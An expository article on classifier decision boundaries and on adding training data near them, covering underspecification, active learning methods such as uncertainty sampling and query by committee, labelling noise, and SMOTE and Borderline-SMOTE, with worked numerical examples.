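# Adding Training Data Near a Classifier's Decision Boundary

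## Decision boundaries and why training data leaves them underdetermined

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into two classes, a diagnostic program may sort photographs of skin into dozens, and a chatbot's safety filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers usually build a classifier by training it on correctly labeled examples, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier usually does well on new inputs similar to those examples. On other kinds of input it can fail in unexpected ways, partly because the examples did not determine where one class should end and the next begin. One remedy is to collect or generate more examples where that boundary is uncertain. Researchers have tried many forms of this since the early 1990s. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how it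 compares with putting the same effort into a larger and more varied set of ordinary examples.

### Boundary and margin

Most modern classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the output switches from one label to another. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, define it as the inputs x for which f_k(x) − f_l(x) = 0, where f_k and f_l are the scores of two competing classes. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, define it without scores. In their definition, an input lies on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two inputs with different labels. This definition applies both to the boundary the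 classifier has learned and to the true boundary, where the correct label changes. A safety filter makes errors where these two boundaries differ. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses.

An input's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure it as the length of the smallest change that alters the input's predicted label. There is no obvious way to measure the length of a change to text, so practitioners often use the gap between the classifier's top two scores instead.

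The distance from a point to the decision boundary depends heavily on direction. In one test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on artificial points with 100 coordinates, in which only one direction carried the label and the rest held noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a randomly chosen three-dimensional slice at right angles to it. Similarly, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary lies far from a typical photograph along most random directions, and that only very strong random noise changes the label. But in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for the nearest boundary around each of 100 small photographs, then the nearest one at right angles to that, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary stayed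 close throughout, and its distance grew slowly as they added directions. The boundary's shape also depends on the space in which it is plotted. In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) found that a trained network's boundary between cats and dogs looked almost straight when plotted in the network's last-layer features. Describing a point as "close to the boundary" is therefore incomplete without the direction and space in which distance is measured.

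### Many rules fit the same examples

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training set but not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on that test. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model in which early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the time a person stays infectious. The early counts determine only that difference, so a fast-spreading disease with a short infectious period fits them exactly as well as a slower one with a long period. Yet the two forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

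The same thing happens in image recognition. The team trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. On held-out photographs, the 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

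D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two of the networks gave the same photograph different labels. Pairs disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions, against 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs from the same classes. The ObjectNet figure should be discounted somewhat because the networks got only about 26% of that collection right, and two wrong answers can easily differ. The variation in accuracy is harder to dismiss because it was larger than randomly scattered errors would produce (p = 0.002). A bigger network with far more pretraining data disagreed with its retrained copies less often, on 9.4% of the ImageNet photographs and 25.3% of the ObjectNet ones, but its disagreement rate rose by at least as large a factor between the two.

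A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in the training data and those a classifier receives in use. Inputs of the new kind are out-of-distribution. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in new contexts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they already thought cancerous. They distinguish this failure from underspecification. The ink could carry information that the rest of the image lacked, so the best possible classifier on the training data would have used it. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule does as well as the shortcut on held-out data, so the training procedure could return either one.

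### A worked example: shape and colour

Suppose the task is to separate circles from squares, so shape determines the label. In 990 of 1,000 training pictures, the circles are red and the squares are blue. The other 10 show blue circles or red squares. A classifier that follows shape makes no training errors, and one that follows colour makes 10, or 1%. If only half of a new set of pictures match this colour pattern, the colour rule gets 50% of them wrong, while the shape rule still makes no errors.

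A 1% handicap may well be too small to keep a network off colour. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that networks tend to learn easier features in preference to the ones that make the object what it is. A large network can even erase the handicap, by following colour in general and memorising the 10 exceptions. More data might help, but the kind matters a great deal:

| Training set | Pictures | Colour and shape conflict in | Training error of the colour rule |
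|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Plus 100 random pictures | 1,100 | about 11 | about 1% |
| Plus 10,000 random pictures | 11,000 | about 110 | about 1% |
| Plus 100 conflicting pictures | 1,100 | 110 | 10% |

A random batch of 100 pictures contains, on average, one on which the two rules disagree. A random batch of 10,000 contains about 100 such pictures, but the colour rule classifies the other 9,900 correctly, so its average error, which is what training minimises, stays low. Adding only the 100 conflicting pictures raises the colour rule's error tenfold, so training now penalises the shortcut.

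The added pictures don't remove the shortcut. Colour still matches shape in 990 of the 1,100 pictures, and the developers would have to add 980 conflicting pictures in all to make colour useless for predicting shape. They also know that colour is the problem, which developers seldom do in practice. A safety filter may rely on particular keywords for a long time before anyone notices.

### Three meanings of "near the boundary"

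Suppose the classifier has learned to use colour. Its boundary then runs through purple, so its lowest-margin inputs are purple objects of any shape. The true boundary runs through shapes halfway between circle and square, so a square with heavily rounded corners is close to it whatever its colour. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs that receive different labels from rules that fit the training data about equally well. It includes blue circles and red squares, including the brightest and most regular ones.

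The classifier labels a bright red, perfectly regular square a circle with high confidence, because its colour is nowhere near purple. The square is also far from the true boundary, since no person would hesitate over it. Uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the inputs the current model is least sure about, would not select this picture while purple objects remained, even though it would expose the shortcut.

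Purple objects are useful because colour doesn't help classify them, so their labels favour the shape rule. Only an experiment can show whether a network also applies that rule to bright red squares. Rounded squares establish where the boundary of the circle category lies, which matters if the new context is full of odd shapes but hardly at all if only the colours have changed.

The region of disagreement looks like the best target in this example, but it is also the hardest to find, because nobody can list all the rules that a network with millions of weights might have learned. Some algorithms search for it by comparing several trained models. If those models have all learned to classify by colour, however, they will give the red square the same label, and the comparison will miss it.

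A boundary example is a training example on or near a decision boundary, and any use of the term must specify whether that boundary is the model's or the true one. Targeted data is a broader term for examples that someone chose or made because they lie near a boundary or in the region of disagreement. The alternative is broad coverage, which means training data spread over the whole range of inputs the classifier may receive.

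### How training points shape a deep network's boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a problem similar to the shape-and-colour one. Their points had two features, either of which was enough for a perfect score. One feature, of small size ε, separated the classes with a single straight cut. Along the other, the two classes alternated in widely spaced stripes. When ε was below 0.2, the network relied on the stripes and almost ignored the straight cut. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, so an ordinary held-out test could not have revealed it. Changing the random seed made no difference. In this toy problem, the learner's built-in bias determined which rule it learned, and a small displacement of the training points reversed the result.

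The team also measured how far a few points can move an existing boundary. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked 100 training images at random. They changed each image just enough to push it across the network's boundary, kept the correct labels and resumed training. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved a long way in the direction of the push. Around 1,000 untouched images it moved much less, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. Examples placed right at the boundary therefore had a mainly local effect, but correcting a general habit such as following colour would require the effect to spread. The experiment gives little sign that it spreads by itself, although tiny changes to pixels are a poor substitute for a blue circle.

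Two other results from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues complicate the choice of examples. Unlike in a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the training points that determine a deep network's boundary need not be the ones nearest to it. This weakens the case for choosing examples by margin alone. Further training can also remove parts of a boundary. When the team trained a CIFAR-10 network for a few more rounds on copies of the images without fine detail, the network lost its sensitivity to fine detail. Fine-tuning on targeted examples alone could plausibly remove other parts of a boundary in the same way.

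A classifier's decision boundary depends partly on the random start of its training. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues retrained several architectures from different random starts and compared their labels at points on planes through triplets of CIFAR-10 images. Two copies of ResNet-18 agreed on roughly 80% to 87% of the points, depending on the optimisation method. Copies of a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, agreed on 70% to 75%, and networks from different design families had substantially different decision regions. Retraining the same architecture therefore reproduced most of its labels, but ResNet-18 copies still disagreed on about an eighth to a fifth of the points, even though the planes run between familiar images, where the data constrain a network most.

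Wrong labels make boundaries less stable. Somepalli and colleagues found that when 20% of the training labels were wrong, networks just large enough to fit the training set had boundaries broken into many small fragments, which differed from run to run. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) also found a pronounced peak in fragmentation with corrupted labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022), the variation in boundaries among 20 networks trained on the same noisy labels correlated closely with their test error. This complicates adding data near the boundary, because people probably mislabel the cases closest to the true boundary most often.

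The random seed used in training can matter much more when inputs come from a new source. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports results for a speech recogniser, which transcribes rather than classifies, fine-tuned under six seeds. On held-out recordings from the training source, the six word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the training source had the highest. The seed also affected how unevenly errors fell on different groups of speakers. This effect grew by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours of clean speech, then shrank, without vanishing, at 960 hours of more varied speech. Adding more clean speech evidently did not make the results less dependent on the seed. Adding variety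 may have helped, but the attempt to separate its effect from that of volume was inconclusive.

Margins depend on the seed as well. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies guaranteed margins, where a proof shows that no change below a given size can alter the label. For networks trained on handwritten digits, seeds that scored well on one test set also scored well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. The correlation fell as low as 31.1% for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost.

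Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature considerably more than the architecture did. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2022 results from Somepalli and colleagues, because Paiton and colleagues mainly compared two ResNets, and the earlier study had already found networks of that broad family to be alike. The training method that made the difference was adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly push training inputs towards or across the current boundary while keeping the correct labels. It moved the boundary further from the images and flattened it, so training on many examples near the boundary does reshape a network.

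Changing a decision boundary does not necessarily improve it. Extra examples of almost any kind tend to help, so a gain after adding targeted data is weak evidence that the targeting helped unless another classifier received the same number of extra examples drawn broadly. Even then, the difference may be due to chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a simulation study for medical imaging, concludes that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another. A small lead based on one training run per classifier may only reflect a good seed. Evaluating any attempt to put training data near a boundary therefore requires knowing what the developers added, which boundary it was near, and whether it helped more than the same amount of broad data.

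## Learners that choose which examples to have labelled

Labels usually cost more than inputs. A news archive can supply hundreds of thousands of unlabelled texts, but somebody has to read and label each one before it can serve as a training example. In active learning, the training algorithm selects the inputs that people label. Most active learning methods select inputs near the model's current boundary or in the region of disagreement, so they are among the earliest attempts at targeted data.

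### Inputs that the algorithm composes

In 1990, Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, trained networks on inputs that their learning algorithm made up. The function to be learned was a small network in which each hidden unit divided the input space with a plane. The algorithm started with one positive and one negative training example, so at least one plane had to cross the line segment between them. To locate a crossing, the algorithm requested the label of the midpoint, kept the half whose ends had different labels, and repeated the step. Once it had found enough points on a plane, it could solve for the plane's position.

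On a problem with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, this method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half of computing. Ordinary training on random examples ran for 150 hours and settled on networks that fitted only 90% of their training data. A program supplied the labels automatically, so the experiment compares computing time and doesn't show which method would do better with the same number of labels.

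Another test in the paper, relevant to broad coverage, was to tell whether a string of 200 binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones, which requires 200 parallel planes. Baum and Lang's search found only 46, yet the resulting network was right 99.7% of the time. The missing planes separated strings with very many or very few ones, which almost never occur at random. Baum and Lang observe that such a gap does little harm as long as the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. If a distribution shift made these strings common, the network would presumably do no better than chance on them.

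The method worked poorly when people supplied the labels. The two researchers described this in a 1992 paper, *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (an oracle is whatever answers the algorithm's requests). Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that the task was to recognise handwritten digits. A typical request showed a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people gave very inconsistent answers. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, adds that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

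Some of those images had no correct label. Others may have been close to the true boundary between two digits, and Angluin and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Repeated halving is also vulnerable to mistakes, because one wrong answer discards the half that contains the boundary, and every later request then falls in the wrong half.

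Angluin and colleagues proposed letting labellers answer "I don't know", and counting anything the final classifier does with those inputs as correct. That seems reasonable for an image that blurs two digits, but it is less useful for a filter that must either block or allow every message.

Inputs that the learner composes work better when the label comes from a measurement. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed experiments on yeast. Each input was a mutant strain in a particular growth medium, and the label was whether it grew. The robot's choices cut the cost of materials 100-fold compared with random experiments, but only threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment.

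For human labellers, the usual solution is to choose among real inputs. Freund, Seung and colleagues distinguish this filtering approach from the constructive one. They also mention that when nothing is known about how the real inputs are distributed, constructed queries can't reduce the number of random examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy. This is because constructed queries don't provide the information that random examples carry about where future inputs will fall.

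### Finding a threshold and finding an interval

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, turned the filtering idea into an algorithm they call selective sampling. The algorithm draws unlabelled inputs from the real source and requests a label only when an input falls in the region of disagreement. An input is in this region if two rules of a permitted kind fit every label collected so far but classify that input differently.

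Let α be the probability that a random input falls in this region. If the true rule is among those permitted and the labels contain no mistakes, any rule that fits the labels has an error rate of at most α, because it can differ from the true rule only inside the region. The chance that one more random example will improve the current rule is also at most α. Random examples therefore become less useful as training goes on, while labelling an example from inside the region always rules out at least one rule that fits the earlier labels.

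In the simplest case, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an input is positive if it is at or above an unknown threshold. The region of disagreement is the gap between the highest input labelled negative and the lowest labelled positive. After 1,000 random labels, the nearest example on each side of a mid-range threshold is about 0.001 away on average, and only about 14 of the labels have narrowed the gap. A learner using selective sampling would see the same 1,000 inputs but request only those labels.

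An algorithm that can request a label for any point does slightly better by always choosing the middle of the gap, which halves the gap each time. Ten labels reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Each further decimal place of precision requires ten times as many labels with random sampling, but only three or four more with halving.

Now suppose the positive inputs fill an interval of width 0.01 somewhere between 0 and 1, and everything else is negative. Halving can't begin until the algorithm has found a positive example. Random draws take 100 labels on average to find one. The first 100 draws have a 37% chance of all missing, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of success.

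Choosing the points freely doesn't help much. An evenly spaced grid finds the interval within 99 labels, and no strategy can do much better in the worst case. This is because the line can be divided into 100 adjoining intervals, any of which might be the positive one, and each negative label eliminates only one of them.

Once the learner has found a positive example, both ends of the interval must be within 0.01 of it. Four halvings at each end, or eight labels in total, locate the ends to within 0.001. The whole search takes about 100 labels for coverage and eight for targeting, against about 1,000 if every label is random. That is roughly 90% fewer labels, compared with 99% fewer for the threshold. If the interval were only 0.001 wide, finding the first positive would take about 1,000 labels, and the method would have no advantage over random labelling.

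The interval is also easy to overlook, because a classifier that labels every input negative is still 99% accurate on held-out data.

### Using two networks to estimate the region

A neural network has too many possible settings for anyone to list the ones that fit the labels, so Cohn and colleagues approximated the region of disagreement with two networks. Both fitted the labelled examples, but one called as few other points positive as possible and the other called as many positive as possible.

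The algorithm trained two networks on the labelled examples plus random unlabelled inputs, which it arbitrarily marked negative for the first network and positive for the second. These invented labels influenced training less than the real ones, and their influence faded as each network came to fit the real ones. The algorithm then drew new inputs and requested labels for those on which the two networks disagreed, so each label it received contradicted one of them.

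They compared this with a simpler method that uses one network and requests labels where its output is between 0.1 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. The task was to learn a shape made of two separate triangles. In one run, the initial random sample contained no points from one of the triangles. After ten rounds of requests, the simpler method had concentrated on the triangle represented in that sample and ignored the other.

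The cause was overconfidence. Networks tend to draw sharp boundaries even through areas where they have no data, so the single network labelled the undiscovered triangle negative with high confidence. With two networks, the one that labelled as much as possible positive would tend to include unexplored areas. The two would then disagree about those areas, and the learner would request labels there. In the triangle experiment, training sets of up to 150 points chosen by the two networks gave consistently lower error than random sets or sets chosen by the simple method.

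The advantage was also large on a problem with 25 numerical inputs, where the true boundary was a single flat cut. Cohn and colleagues fitted curves to the error rates, and at 150 examples these curves give about 4% error for selected data and 13% for random data. On a more practical task, the gain was small. The aim was to predict whether an electrical power system with given loads would be secure, and all the networks started from 500 random examples:

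| Examples added to the first 500 | Error with selected examples | Error with random examples | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.17% | 5.47% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 4.21% | 4.82% | 12.7% |

The paper gives the first reduction as 10.7%, which doesn't match its own error rates. The algorithm chose all the examples in each batch at once, without updating the region between choices, which probably made it less effective. In the 25-input problem, error fell as the team split the selection into smaller, more frequent batches.

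A more basic limit affects large models. When a rule is complicated, the learner's few remaining errors could be in many places, so the region of disagreement may cover nearly everything until the rule is almost learned. Cohn and colleagues conclude that selective sampling may not take effect until it is no longer needed.

The same thing happens when inputs have many dimensions. If a linear classifier has 1,000 weights and 500 labelled examples, then for practically any new input, some choices of weights that fit all 500 labels make it positive and others make it negative. The region of disagreement therefore includes almost every input, so selecting from it is nearly the same as selecting at random. Cohn and colleagues suggest estimating how the possible rules split on each input, since an input that splits them evenly is more informative than one that only a few classify differently from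 the rest.

One method, query by committee, trains several models that fit the same labels and selects the inputs on which their votes are most evenly split. Freund and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of unlabelled inputs examined, and the error still falls almost as fast as if people had labelled all m. The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, that some rule classifies everything perfectly, and that the committee is a random draw from all the rules that fit the labels. Retraining a network from several random starts doesn't meet the last condition, because the copies may all learn the same shortcut.

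### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, dropped the committee and used one classifier's doubts about its own predictions. Their algorithm, uncertainty sampling, works as follows:

1. Train an initial classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Apply it to every unlabelled input.
3. Select the b inputs about which it is least certain.
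4. Have a person label them.
5. Retrain on all the labels so far, and return to step 2.

With two classes, the least certain input is the one whose probability of being positive is closest to 0.5. With more classes, there are several ways to measure uncertainty. Let P(y|x) be the probability the classifier assigns to label y for input x, and let y₁ and y₂ be its most likely and second most likely labels.

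- Least confidence selects the input with the largest value of 1 − P(y₁|x).
- Margin selects the input with the smallest value of P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x).
- Entropy selects the input with the largest value of −Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x), where the sum runs over all the labels.

These measures always agree when there are two classes. With three classes, each can prefer a different input:

| Probabilities of the three labels | 1 − P(y₁) | P(y₁) − P(y₂) | Entropy in bits | Selected by |
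|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 | Margin |
| 0.47, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1.39 | Least confidence |
| 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 | Entropy |

Margin selects the input closest to the boundary between two particular classes, while entropy favours inputs for which many labels remain plausible.

Lewis and Gale tested the algorithm on 371,454 headlines from the Associated Press newswire. They defined ten topics, the commonest of which covered about one headline in 200. Each run started from three headlines known to belong to the topic and added four more in each of 249 rounds, making 999 in all. They compared uncertainty sampling with random selection and with relevance sampling, which selects the inputs most likely to belong to the topic. Their measure was the F score, which combines the share of the topic's headlines that the classifier finds with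 the share of its selections that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. The results for five of the topics show the range:

| Topic | 999 labels, uncertainty sampling | 999 labels, relevance sampling | All 319,463 training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| burma | 0.653 | 0.201 | 0.464 |
| bonds | 0.636 | 0.541 | 0.509 |
| hostages | 0.477 | 0.177 | 0.498 |
| quayle | 0.386 | 0.140 | 0.493 |
| tickertalk | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.047 |

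In some cases, random selection needed 500 times as many labels to match uncertainty sampling, but that figure probably exaggerates the benefit. On six of the ten topics, the classifier trained on 999 selected headlines beat the one trained on the full set, so the training method was making poor use of large datasets. Lewis and Gale acknowledge this and suspect that the classifier was keeping too many words as features.

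Classifiers trained on random samples of 1,000 headlines mostly did very badly, but those samples contained very few positive examples. For a topic such as bonds, such a sample includes only one or two besides the initial three. Almost any method that found more positives would have done better. Relevance sampling is a fairer comparison because it also looks for positives, and uncertainty sampling beat it on all ten topics. Headlines near the model's boundary were evidently more useful than additional clear examples of the topic.

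When classes are balanced, the gain can be smaller. Settles describes a classifier that sorted 2,000 internet posts, half about baseball and half about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

The three starting examples also matter. In the interval problem, nearly all the labels were used to find the first positive, whereas Lewis and Gale's runs started with three positives. When those three headlines happened to be unrepresentative of their topic, uncertainty sampling took considerably longer to find any more positives.

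### Confident mistakes and sampling bias

Uncertainty sampling can settle on the wrong boundary and stay there however many labels it receives. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show this with points on a line. The points form four groups, and the classifier must separate positives from negatives with a single threshold:

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
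|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

A small random sample will probably contain only points from the two large groups, so the first threshold lands between them, in the third group. The most uncertain points are then also in the third group, so the algorithm requests their labels and gradually settles on that group's midpoint. This threshold misclassifies the whole second group, for an error rate of 5%. A threshold to the left of the second group would misclassify only half of the third, for an error rate of 2.5%. But the classifier is confident that the second group is negative, so the algorithm never requests a label there and never finds the better threshold.

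This is the same failure as with the undiscovered triangle. A shortcut can also cause it, as with the bright red square. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse when the data has many dimensions, because an overlooked group could be in more places.

Increasing the initial random sample from 10 points to 60 reduces the chance of missing the second group from 60% to about 5%. The learner can also keep selecting some inputs at random throughout. If one label in five goes to a random input, 300 labels include 60 random ones, and the chance of missing the group entirely is again about 5%.

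However, a few random examples may have little influence among hundreds of selected ones. Some algorithms correct for this by giving every input at least a small chance of selection and counting each selected example 1/p times in training, where p is its probability of selection. For example, if the classifier is confident about an input and the input has only a one in ten chance of selection, it counts ten times when selected. On average, the weighted training set has the same make-up as the original data, but a few heavily weighted examples can make the result erratic.

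Dasgupta and Hsu's algorithm uses the natural grouping of the data. It first arranges the unlabelled inputs into a tree of clusters, with large clusters dividing into smaller ones. It then requests labels for random points within clusters and splits the clusters whose labels turn out to be mixed. It soon stops requesting labels from clusters that appear to contain only one class. Because it chooses points at random within each cluster, a confident but mistaken classifier can't cause it to overlook a group. If the tree contains m clusters that are almost pure, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to m.

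This algorithm can also request labels where they don't help. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size, one in which 5% of the points have the minority label and one in which 50% do. The algorithm requests ten times as many labels from the second. If no further division can separate the classes there, those labels are wasted, while a few more in the first cluster might have removed all its errors. Random sampling would then do better.

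### Outliers and examples that no model can learn

A model can learn little from the label of an input close to its decision boundary. Settles illustrates this with an isolated point that lies exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier. Uncertainty sampling selects this point first, although its label would provide almost no information about the rest of the data.

A common correction multiplies an input's uncertainty by its average similarity to the unlabelled data, raised to a power β that sets how much similarity counts. If β is 1, an outlier with an uncertainty of 1.0 and an average similarity of 0.1 scores 0.1. A more typical input with an uncertainty of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.5 scores 0.4, so the algorithm selects it instead.

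A density correction gives rare inputs lower priority for labelling. This is a problem for anyone preparing for a distribution shift, because inputs that are rare today may be common where the classifier will be used. The correction makes sense only if the unlabelled data resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

When a learner selects several inputs at once, the most uncertain ones may also be near-copies of each other. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above a probability of 0.5 and half from just below, which normally prevented more than half of a batch from being exact duplicates. Settles describes a more general rule that prefers inputs unlike those already labelled but similar to many that remain unlabelled. Favouring diversity in this way spreads a batch over more of the uncertain inputs, but it can't bring in a group that the selection has already excluded.

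Other inputs remain uncertain however much data the model receives. Settles explains this with a standard result for models that predict a number, in which the expected squared error at an input is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in the correct answer that the input's features can't explain. Bias is the error from using a kind of model that can't represent the right rule. Variance is the error that depends on which training examples the model received. Choosing better examples can reduce only the variance.

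A classifier's uncertainty doesn't separate these parts. If the label depends on something outside the input, such as an earlier message, the best possible prediction may be close to 50%, and the input will keep appearing at the top of the list. Asking for more examples like it uses up labels without improving the model.

An alternative is to estimate how much labelling each candidate would reduce the model's error on the remaining data. This method is less likely to select outliers and unlearnable inputs, because labelling them is unlikely to reduce the error much. However, the algorithm must retrain the model for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 candidates and two classes, selecting one example takes 20,000 rounds of training. Settles reports that researchers have often had to consider only a sample of the candidates or use approximate training.

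### Wrong labels near the boundary

Labelling mistakes can do more harm to targeted data than to random data. In the threshold example, halving needed ten correct answers in a row. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Random sampling is less sensitive to mistakes because no label affects which example is labelled next.

The natural remedy is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. With five people per question and the same 10% error rate, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. The search then succeeds about 92% of the time and takes 50 labels, still far fewer than 1,000 random labels.

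But people probably make more mistakes as they approach the true boundary. The number of answers needed to keep the majority's error rate below 1% rises very steeply:

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Answers needed per question |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 40% | about 130 |
| 49% | about 13,500 |

If the error rate approaches 50% at the boundary, the last few halvings can require more labels than all the others combined. The logarithmic reduction in labels from the noise-free calculation can then disappear. How much of it remains depends on how quickly people become reliable as inputs move away from the boundary.

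Repeating a question also helps only if the mistakes are independent. Angluin and colleagues distinguish independent mistakes from persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer. If the instructions for labellers are unclear about a type of case, a hundred people may misread them in the same way, and the majority answer will be wrong. The developers have to correct the instructions, or let people mark the case as undecided and leave it out of training.

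Uncertainty sampling can work even when some labels are wrong. Lewis and Gale assigned topics automatically from keywords, so their bonds category included the obituary of an ornithologist named James Bond. Uncertainty sampling still scored higher on that topic than training on the full dataset. These errors came from accidents of wording, though, and labels that people found hard to decide would be a tougher test.

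### The cost of checking the result

Lewis and Gale left open the question of when to stop requesting labels. This can't be decided from the selected examples, because they are unusually difficult by design and the classifier's error rate on them is not its error rate in use. Measuring the error rate in use requires labelling a separate random sample, which reduces the number of labels saved.

For a rare class, this sample can be much larger than the training set. Lewis and Gale trained each classifier on 999 headlines and tested it on 51,991, of which only 60 belonged to the bonds topic. They got their labels for free from the newswire's keywords. A team that had to pay for labels could train such a classifier cheaply, but would have to label tens of thousands of randomly chosen headlines to measure just as precisely how many bond stories it missed.

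## Generated images and data points between two classes

Active learning still needs a person to label every input it selects. Developers can avoid that work by generating new examples and labelling them automatically. Many of these methods place the new examples between two classes, where labels are least certain. People couldn't reliably label the blurred digits in Baum and Lang's experiments. Such examples are still hard to label correctly when the labelling is automatic, but the problem is harder to notice.

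### Interpolating between examples of a rare class

In a table of medical records or bank transactions, the class that matters may make up only 1% of the rows. Duplicating those rows gives them more weight in training, but the classifier may simply memorise them. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), published in 2002, creates new rows instead. It takes an example x from the rare class, picks one of its k nearest neighbours in that class, x′, and adds a new rare example at a random point on the line between them:

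new example = x + u(x′ − x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

SMOTE ignores where the common class lies. Borderline-SMOTE, from 2005, creates new examples only around rare examples that have many neighbours in the common class. *Survey of resampling techniques for improving classification performance in unbalanced datasets* (2016) sets out the rule. For each rare example, the algorithm finds the m nearest neighbours in the whole training set and counts those in the common class. It skips the example as noise if all m are in the common class, and as safe if fewer than half are. It applies SMOTE to the remaining examples, which are labelled "in danger". The method estimates the true boundary from the neighbours' labels, without using a trained classifier.

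In this example, each row has one measurement, with m = 3 and k = 2. The rare class has the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. The common class has 6, 7, 8 and every whole number from 10 to 20.

| Rare value | Three nearest values | Number from the common class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 0 | Safe |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | Safe |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 0 | Safe |
| 5 | 3, 6, 7 | 2 | In danger |
| 9 | 8, 10, and 7 or 11 | 3 | Noise |

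Borderline-SMOTE therefore starts only from 5, whose two nearest rare neighbours are 3 and 2. With neighbour 3 and u = 0.5, the new value is 5 + 0.5 × (3 − 5) = 4. With neighbour 2 and u = 0.3, it is 4.1. Every new value falls between 2 and 5, on the rare side of the gap between the classes.

Plain SMOTE would also start from 9. The midpoint between 9 and its nearest rare neighbour, 5, is 7, so SMOTE could add a rare example where the training data has a common one. Borderline-SMOTE avoids this only because k is small. If k were 4, the value 9 would count as a neighbour of 5, and Borderline-SMOTE could also add a rare example at 7.

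A second version, Borderline-SMOTE2, also interpolates towards neighbours in the common class. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) explains that the new point goes less than halfway from the rare example to the common one. Moving 0.4 of the way from a rare example at 5 to a common one at 6 gives 5.4, which the algorithm labels rare, although the true boundary could be below 5.4. In the 2016 survey's own test, on 680 rare and 6,320 common examples, classifiers found 78% of the rare class with the first version and 80% with the second.

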